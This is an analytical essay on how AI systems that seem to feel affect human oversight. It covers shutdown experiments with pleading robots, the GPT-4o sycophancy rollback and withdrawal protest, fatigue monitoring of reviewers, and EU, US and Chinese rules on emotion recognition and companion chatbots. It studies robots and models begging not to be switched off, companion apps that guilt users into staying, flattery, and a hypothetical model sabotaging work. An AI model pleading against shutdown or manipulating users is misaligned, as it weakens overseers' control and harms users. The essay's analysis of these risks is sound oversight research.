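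Participants knew beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off with a dial, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to do it, every version of the robot begged to stay on. Its speech slowed down as they turned the dial. All 38 switched it off, but some took much longer than others:

| Robot's suggestions | Polite robot | Pushy robot |
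|---|---|---|
| Good | 34.5 seconds (8 people) | 15.3 seconds (8 people) |
| Poor | 17.7 seconds (11 people) | 11.8 seconds (11 people) |

Both intelligence and politeness lengthened the delay. However, the groups were very small, and times in the slowest group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results. The experiment also cannot show what effect the begging had, because every robot begged.

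*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) tested that directly. The study analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. For half of them it joked and talked about itself, and for the rest it kept to the task. A voice over a loudspeaker then said they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half the sessions, Nao pleaded with them not to and said it was scared it would stay dark.

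| Robot's reaction | People who left it on | Average hesitation of those who switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Objected | 13 of 43 (30%) | 10.0 seconds |
| Stayed silent | 1 of 42 (2%) | 4.7 seconds |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although with so few people the true rate of refusal could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three mentioned that they had a free choice, which is a fair reading of "if you would like to", so not everyone who left Nao on was resisting an instruction.

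The robot's friendliness affected people's hesitation less than its objection to being switched off. The joking robot was more likeable, and people who liked it more were more stressed afterwards, but they were not clearly less likely to switch it off. People hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds, when a previously businesslike robot suddenly pleaded. When the same plea followed a friendly conversation, they hesitated for only 6.2 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst surprised people because it contradicted their impression of a machine. Participants with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about as long to switch the robot off whether or not it objected.

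All of Bartneck's participants switched off a begging robot when the experimenter told them to, while almost a third of those who heard the Nao robot object left it on when they had a choice. In two earlier experiments described by Horstmann and colleagues, every participant obeyed an order to harm a robot, by giving it the maximum electric shock in one and smashing it with a hammer in the other. These experiments used different robots, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an organisation can take the simple precaution of writing down when an overseer must stop the system, so that she does not have to treat stopping it as a personal choice.

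None of the participants was an overseer in the full sense, because the robots had done nothing wrong and leaving them on endangered nobody. Someone who had just seen a system harm a patient would have a much stronger reason to switch it off, so the experiments may overstate the problem. They may also understate it, since a nurse could work beside the same machine for years instead of ten minutes. How much a delay matters also depends on the task. Twenty seconds could be fatal with a factory robot but would hardly matter to a company that takes weeks to withdraw a chatbot.

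The way a machine stops affects how people see it, even when it never speaks. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm that seemed to follow their work. When the students switched it off, the arm either lost power at once or slowly folded in on itself. Most who saw the sudden stop described it as a kind of death, while most who saw the slow one said the robot had gone to sleep. A gentler shutdown could spare overseers some distress, but the slow one also made the arm seem more likeable and more alive, which might make people more reluctant to switch it off the next time.

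### Pleas from a language model

Research on language models has come close to reproducing this situation. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with GPT-4o, in which they could harm the model for a small bonus. The model vividly described its suffering when they harmed it and thanked them when they refrained. Participants harmed it in 1.4 of the three rounds on average, and they became less willing to do so as the game went on. They were generally sceptical that AI systems can suffer.

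The bonus was small, so participants gave up little by holding back, and some may simply have disliked reading about pain. Harming a system for money also differs from stopping one that is doing damage. The participants' scepticism is the important detail for oversight. If people respond to simulated suffering they do not believe in, then training that only tells overseers "the model has no feelings" may not stop them from hesitating.

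In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain why knowledge may not be enough. People normally encounter fluent, responsive language only from other people, so they perceive a mind behind the words, much as they see faces in clouds. The researchers call this linguistic pareidolia. They add that the impression may be stronger than the evidence for it, but that this doesn't make every attribution of a mind wrong.

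The attachment trial by Kirk and colleagues included something closer to a shutdown, because participants learned that the servers would close and then chose whether to say goodbye. They could not keep the model running, so their goodbyes are evidence of attachment but not of resistance to a shutdown. A better experiment would give trained reviewers a language model that makes serious mistakes, ask them to stop it when the mistakes pass a stated limit, and vary only whether it pleads to be kept running. The researchers would count the mistakes that got through while each reviewer hesitated.

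### Monitoring the overseer

Monitoring the overseer may be the most promising use of emotion-reading software in oversight. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to all of the four conditions for effective oversight except causal power. A tired supervisor misses things, struggles to concentrate and may stop caring whether she does the task well.

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" in people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. An agent asks for permission so often that its user eventually approves requests without reading them. As people do less of the work themselves, they also lose some of the skill they would need to take over.

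*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of how dull overseeing AI can be. In four workshops, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses, and wanted to feel that they were contributing something. The workshops were too small to establish how common these reactions are, and did not test whether a better design would help people catch more errors.

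Fatigue detection is most developed in vehicles, where a camera can follow the driver's eyelids. *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (Fitzharris et al., 2017) studied such a system in an Australian truck fleet. Compared with a period without warnings, fatigue events fell by 66% when the system alerted drivers in the cab, and by 95% when the company also contacted them. This is encouraging evidence that alarms work, particularly when an employer acts on them. But the study measured signs of fatigue, and drivers can miss hazards even with their eyes open.

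Generalizing from drivers to reviewers of AI output is a larger step. Drowsiness is visible in the eyelids, but a bored reviewer who approves everything may look wide awake. Stress is even harder to detect, because its cause can't be identified from body signals. Even an accurate alarm reduces missed errors only if someone can take over the work.

Suppose a reviewer sees 20 faulty outputs a day, spread evenly over the shift. She misses 20% of them when she is alert and 50% when she is tired, and she is tired for a quarter of the day. The table uses these invented figures to compare four arrangements, assuming that a rested colleague also misses 20%:

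| Arrangement | Faulty outputs missed per day |
|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5.5 |
| An alarm detects 80% of her tired time, but nobody takes over | 5.5 |
| The same alarm, and a rested colleague takes over | 4.3 |
| Fixed rotation that prevents tiredness altogether | 4.0 |

The alarm prevents about a fifth of the missed errors in this example, provided a colleague can relieve her. The fixed rotation does slightly better without filming anyone's face, though no real rota prevents all tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, along with training overseers to recognise their own fatigue. An organisation can also measure missed errors by planting known mistakes among the outputs, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. This method would detect inattention even in a reviewer who looks alert.

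Monitoring an overseer for stress and fatigue could weaken oversight if it gave managers an excuse to ignore her. She may be stressed because the system is failing, in which case her stress is a reason to listen to her. Under a sensible rule, a fatigue alarm could trigger a second review before an approval takes effect, but could never delay or cancel a decision to stop the system. Stopping a chatbot unnecessarily is usually an inconvenience, while approving a bad output may cause serious harm. The rule would need more care in an aircraft or an operating theatre, where stopping the system can also be dangerous.

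### Withdrawing GPT-4o

Companies face a different difficulty when users love a product that someone else is responsible for correcting. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for more than a year, shows how quickly a company can correct a model and how strongly users may object.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

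This oversight took place in the systemic layer, and it worked fairly quickly once the update was public. It also exposed a weakness in monitoring, since users' immediate approval had helped cause the problem. A company that measures only whether users like a reply may mistake flattery for improvement.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the protest that followed through 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from nine days that month. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for practical purposes, such as creative work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

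Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Altman wrote on Reddit that the company had heard the protesters (Fortune, 2026). On 29 January, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after its first removal. In the same announcement, the company explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they liked GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

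By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026), but that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Fortune reports that some of them tried to build their own copies using the access to GPT-4o that OpenAI still sold to software developers. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that this access continued after the model left ChatGPT, so removing a model from one product does not necessarily end its use.

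The protest is an imperfect example of attachment blocking a safety measure. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a better model, not as a replacement for a dangerous one, so restoring GPT-4o did not reverse a declared safety decision. Attachment was also not the only motive. Lai found that many users objected to losing the choice of model without warning, which is a reasonable complaint about any tool that people rely on for work. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag have reason to express themselves strongly.

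The case is better evidence that attachment makes correction more expensive. Suppose a company suspects that a popular model is harmful and considers only its own costs. It would withdraw the model if

probability of harm × cost of the harm > cost of replacement + cost of angering users

Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm would cost the company $20 million and replacing the system would cost $1 million. The company should act once the probability of harm exceeds 5%. If replacing the system would also anger users, at a cost of another $4 million, the company would wait until the probability exceeds 25%. The danger to users is the same in both cases, but the company needs much stronger evidence before it acts in the second. Harm to people outside the company would make the delay worse, because the company may leave it out of the calculation.

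A company can limit the backlash from withdrawing a model if it prepares before an emergency. It can announce retirement dates early, let people export their work and let them choose between several current models. In an emergency, it may have no time for these steps. OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic update after only three days, and users could go back to a version they already knew. A harmful trait discovered after a year of daily use would be harder to remove, because some users might see it as part of the model's character.

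### Whether AI should appear to feel

These difficulties lead some people to conclude that developers should not let AI systems appear to have feelings. The argument from oversight is as follows:

1. People must sometimes stop or change an AI system, whatever it seems to want.
2. Apparent feelings make people less willing to do so.
3. A system's expressions of feeling are poor evidence that it feels anything.
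4. Developers should therefore prevent systems from appearing to feel.

Premise 1 would be true even if systems did have feelings, since people sometimes have to restrain one another. The experiment with Nao supports premise 2, although its participants were students with nothing at stake. Experiments on companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues also support it indirectly, as emotional appeals kept people in a conversation after they had said goodbye. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that these appeals increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. But those users had little to lose by staying, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a professional with a duty to stop a harmful system would act.

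Premise 3 is plausible for language models, which can produce a convincing plea whether or not they feel anything. But if pleas are poor evidence of feeling, their absence is also poor evidence that a system feels nothing. A developer who removes every plea makes the overseer's decision easier without finding out whether the system has any experience of being switched off.

The conclusion also goes further than the argument requires. An overseer may benefit from knowing that a model is in a state resembling desperation, because such states can change what it does. The overseer could read this from a gauge or a written log, without the system expressing emotion in its voice. Developers could forbid a system to plead with the people who correct it and still let them inspect its internal states. This arrangement is close to what Picard wanted for HAL.

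The strongest objection is that people might have obligations to such a system. If it did feel, an overseer's compassion would be fitting and her hesitation would show good judgement, while a design that hid its distress would lead her to mistreat it without knowing. On this view, it is wrong to treat every delay in the experiments as an error, because the people who felt sorry for Nao were mistaken only if Nao had nothing to fear.

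Compassion and oversight are compatible, however. A vet can pity a frightened dog and still sedate it before it bites somebody. The fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues describe include giving proper weight to the interests of everyone affected, and a system that could suffer would arguably be among them. Compassion might then lead an overseer to intervene differently, by pausing the system instead of deleting it, keeping a saved copy, or withdrawing a task it can never complete. Bartneck's participants had no such option, because they believed switching the robot off would permanently destroy its personality.

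Believing that AI systems feel might even make some people better overseers of the companies that build them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to imagine working for a technology company ten years from now and believing that its largest model had subjective experience. When the scenario had no safeguards, 56% opposed the project and 22% supported it. With safeguards, 18% opposed it and 56% supported it. People often behave differently in imagined jobs than in real ones, where they have salaries to lose. Still, the answers suggest that concern for a system can lead people to demand more control over a project, as well as to protect the system from control.

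The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo (2025) propose a compromise in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, arguing that a system should evoke emotional reactions that suit its capacities and its moral status (how far its interests matter for their own sake). A designer can evoke too much emotion, for instance with a spreadsheet that begs users not to close it, or too little, with a system that can suffer but looks like a spreadsheet. A designer can also evoke the wrong kind, for instance by giving a suffering system a cheerful face.

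The policy addresses both sides of the argument in principle, since it opposes false pleas as well as concealed distress, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows the moral status of current language models. A designer who thinks there is a small chance that a model can suffer has to decide how it should appear to users, and experts who disagree about that chance will disagree about the right appearance. One modest option is for the system to use plain language and to tell users who ask that its moral status is an open question. This would at least avoid pushing overseers towards confidence either way.

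Matching a system's appearance to its moral status would not by itself make it easy to stop. If a model did deserve concern, designers following the policy would give it an appearance that evokes concern, and overseers might then hesitate, with good reason, when it needed to be stopped. Designers can reduce that risk by separating the stop control from the conversation. The supervisor at the housing association could pause the chatbot from another screen, where she would not see its pleas, and a colleague could read any objection afterwards. Objections that contain facts should reach her sooner. If the chatbot reports that a tenant has just mentioned suicide and is waiting for a reply, the supervisor should see that before she pauses it, so that somebody can take over the conversation.

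## Laws on reading and imitating emotion

Under the European Union (EU) AI Act, adopted in 2024, the housing association could use a camera to check whether its supervisor is falling asleep, but usually not to check whether she is anxious. The Act has detailed rules for systems that read emotions from faces, voices and bodies, but does much less about chatbots that seem to care. California, New York and China have written rules specifically for companion chatbots.

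### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data here means data that software extracts from physical or behavioural characteristics, such as facial expressions, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm, and it doesn't have to reveal who the person is.

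Employers and educational institutions may not use emotion recognition systems, except for medical or safety reasons. Most other uses are legal but classed as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight. Organisations that use a permitted system must also inform the people exposed to it.

The workplace ban was not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025). The Act bases the ban partly on the scientific dispute over whether expressions reveal feelings, and also on the weak position of workers and students. On the science, it cites limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, the same criteria Barrett and colleagues used. Better accuracy would not remove the case for a ban, because a system that read an employee's feelings correctly would intrude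 on them even more.

Some of the rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates appear in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
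| Duty to inform people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for other emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI safety components in products such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Mayer Brown adds that a high-risk system in service before the rules start to apply to it has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. A shop that installs software in early 2027 to read customers' moods could therefore use it for years without meeting the rules.

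### Smiles, fatigue and typed text

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission would apply the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| Use | Emotion recognition? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | No | Not banned |
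| A shop infers from a frown that an employee is unhappy | Yes | Banned |
| A camera detects that a lorry driver is tired | No | Not banned |
| An employer measures its office staff's anxiety | Yes | Banned |
| Software judges the tone of an article from its words | No | Not banned |
| An employer infers emotions from how staff type | Yes | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by voice | Yes | Banned |
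| A call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice | Yes | High-risk |

The Act covers visible expressions, such as smiles, when a system uses them to infer emotions, and the Commission warns that companies cannot escape the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". An employer might still try to avoid the ban by having software only count smiles and leaving managers to decide who is unfriendly. That case is harder to classify because the manager makes the inference.

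Fatigue falls outside the definition because the Act treats it as a physical state, like pain. An employer could therefore use a drowsiness alarm for people who review AI output, subject to data protection law. However, the Commission does not accept general stress monitoring as a health or safety measure, and it considers systems that detect burnout or depression at work to be banned. It makes an exception where stress or poor concentration creates a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the readings to judge performance.

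Typed text is the most important gap for chatbots. Suppose the dismissed man had earlier complained to his employer's own chatbot. The ban would not apply if the chatbot labelled him angry because of his words, but it would if the chatbot used the speed and rhythm of his typing. The ban therefore depends on the kind of data used rather than how much it reveals, since his words might well be better evidence of his anger than his typing.

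This gap depends partly on the Commission's interpretation. The article containing the ban refers to AI systems that infer a person's emotions, without mentioning biometric data. The Commission interprets the ban as limited to inferences from biometric data so that it matches the Act's definition of emotion recognition. A court could disagree, and the employer's analysis of typed complaints might then be illegal.

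Another EU law already goes further for people who work through platforms such as delivery apps. The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process any personal data on workers' emotional or psychological state, not only biometric data.

Whether the same software is allowed can depend on the setting. The Commission allows a language-learning app to read a user's emotions at home, but not if a school requires students to use the app. Job applicants have the same protection as employees. An employer may use emotion recognition to train staff if personnel managers do not see the results and the results cannot affect anyone's job. Under the medical exception, an employer may also use it to help an autistic employee understand colleagues. The safety exception covers only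 life and health, so a shop could not rely on it to catch employees who steal.

### High-risk uses and the duty to inform

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) give examples of emotion recognition that is legal but high-risk. One is a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood and suggests improvements, which counts as high-risk even if nobody else sees the results. Another is a police body camera whose software flags an "aggressive posture" to predict whether someone is about to fight.

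The duty to inform applies to these uses as well. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in final form on 20 July, people must be told about the system by the time they are first exposed to it. For a computer game, a message before the game starts would be enough. The duty also covers software that analyses recordings afterwards.

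Under the AI Act, an organisation only has to tell people that it is using emotion recognition. It does not have to explain why, though data protection law may require that. An organisation that breaks this duty can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The police do not have to inform people when the law permits them to use such a system to detect, prevent or investigate crime, provided there are safeguards for people's rights.

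Digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, campaigned for a much wider ban. They objected that the Act leaves police and migration authorities free to use a technology with a weak scientific basis on people who have little power to refuse. The body camera example supports their objection. A frightened man whom the software wrongly labels aggressive has more to lose than an office worker it wrongly labels bored, and he may never learn that it assessed him.

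The groups' objection is strongest for police and border controls, and weaker for a smartwatch that its owner chose to wear. Defenders of the narrower ban can argue that a customer who dislikes a shop's cameras can go elsewhere, but someone stopped by the police cannot. Defenders can also point to the high-risk rules, which require human oversight and other safeguards, but those rules offer little protection before December 2027.

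### Manipulation by a chatbot that seems to care

The Act also bans some kinds of manipulation in every setting, whether or not the system reads emotions. A system breaks the main rule if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect.
3. The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

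Seeming to care does not meet these conditions by itself. A chatbot that comforts a widow and then gives her sound advice has not harmed her, and the Commission says the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if the chatbot claimed to love her to get her to put her savings into a worthless investment, because the claim would be deceptive, it would change her decision, and she could lose her savings.

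Companion apps that use guilt to keep users from leaving fall between these two cases. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, even the most successful appeal kept users for less than two extra minutes, which would probably not count as significant harm. A regulator would need evidence that such appeals do serious damage when users encounter them every night for a year, and the existing trials are too short to provide it.

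Sycophancy is even harder to fit into the rule, because a company that trains a model on user ratings may get flattery it never wanted. An unintended effect can meet the second condition, but the first refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. Farina's view that carelessness is enough for manipulation would cover more of these cases than the Act's wording clearly does.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires that the system distort behaviour and cause significant harm. Loneliness is not listed, so a lonely adult would have to show that their loneliness was part of a specific social situation.

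Chatbots must also disclose that they are AI systems. Under the Commission's July guidelines, one prominent notice is enough for most chatbots, but periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions because users may become emotionally attached or dependent. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems likely to be confused about it. These rules prevent deception about whether a chatbot is an AI but do little about flattery, which swayed participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues even when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

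### Human oversight in the Act

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Under its main provisions, as quoted in the *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

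These provisions match two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The stop button gives an overseer causal power, and being able to interpret the output helps with epistemic access. The provisions do much less to make her willing to use the button. The provision on automation bias could apply if a system's warmth made her trust its answers too much. But an overseer who hesitates because a system begs not to be stopped may not trust its answers at all, so a warning about over-reliance would not address her hesitation.

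Article 14 does not cover most chatbots that seem to care. The European Commission's draft guidelines do not treat text-based companions as high-risk in themselves, but a companion may become high-risk if its maker intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. Two apps could therefore offer the same sympathy while only one has to meet the oversight rules.

According to Mayer Brown, the draft treats high-risk uses as intended if a company presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. The maker of a general voice assistant therefore has a reason to state in its instructions that the product is not intended for emotion recognition. It would also have to keep the feature out of its advertising, because promotional material helps define the system's intended purpose.

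### Companion chatbots in California, New York and China

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It applies to systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, partly by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted emotional questions. Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service.

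California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but excludes those that only provide customer service. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Users known to be minors get a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is artificial, along with a suggestion to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

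China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in December 2025, in draft measures on human-like AI services. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. They could not design services to replace users' social contacts, and companion services could not obstruct users who wanted to leave.

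| Issue | EU AI Act | New York | California | China's December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders during long use | Likely necessary for companions | Every three hours | Every three hours for known minors | After two hours |
| Procedure for suicidal users | No specific rule for companions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a person taking over |
| Rule against obstructing a goodbye | Only if it meets the manipulation test | No | No | Yes |
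| Reading users' emotions | Restricted if biometric | Must detect signs of suicidal thoughts | Needs a procedure for suicidal thoughts | Must assess emotions and dependence |

The Chinese draft comes closest to addressing attachment, because it covers how a company keeps people using its service as well as what it tells them about the service. But it would also require companies to monitor users' feelings, an intrusion of the kind that the EU restricts when the data are biometric. If a system mistook grief for dependence, it might interrupt someone who was using the chatbot sensibly. The American laws require less monitoring, but a company could follow their reminder rules and still make its chatbot as flattering as it liked.

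### The IEEE standard on emulated empathy

Technical standards can address design questions that these laws leave open. In 2024 the IEEE published IEEE 7014, a standard on ethical considerations in "emulated empathy". The term covers systems that detect or respond to people's emotional states, without implying that the systems share them. The working group that McStay chairs has since turned to general-purpose AI systems that act as a user's partner or assistant.

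The standard concerns imitated empathy rather than one type of data, so it can cover a text-only companion that falls outside the EU's definition of emotion recognition. It is voluntary, and companies face no fine for ignoring it. It would have more force if a hospital or government department required suppliers to follow it.

### Which capabilities the laws reach

Emotion recognition is the only one of the four affective capabilities that the AI Act regulates by name, and only when it uses biometric data. A company that analysed transcripts of customer calls instead of the customers' voices could probably avoid both the high-risk rules and the duty to inform people about emotion recognition, though general data protection law would still apply.

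The Act barely regulates emotional understanding. A chatbot can work out from a typed story that a user feels guilty, and what would make the guilt worse, without any biometric data. The Act can apply to a company that uses this understanding to manipulate the user and cause significant harm, but it does not limit the ability itself. Such limits would be hard to justify, because a chatbot needs the same understanding to give good advice.

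The laws on AI companions apply most directly to displayed empathy, because they define a companion partly by how the system relates to its users. They regulate some of the practices around that empathy, such as reminders and crisis procedures. None of the American or European rules requires a company to test whether its chatbot's warmth makes its advice less accurate, although developers could run such a test before releasing a model.

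Functional emotions fall outside all the definitions of emotion recognition, which concern the emotions of people. The AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to reduce those risks. If a developer found that a state resembling desperation made such a model sabotage its users' work, that duty might require it to fix the problem. But the duty would apply because of the sabotage, and the developer would have no specific duty to measure the state or let overseers see it.
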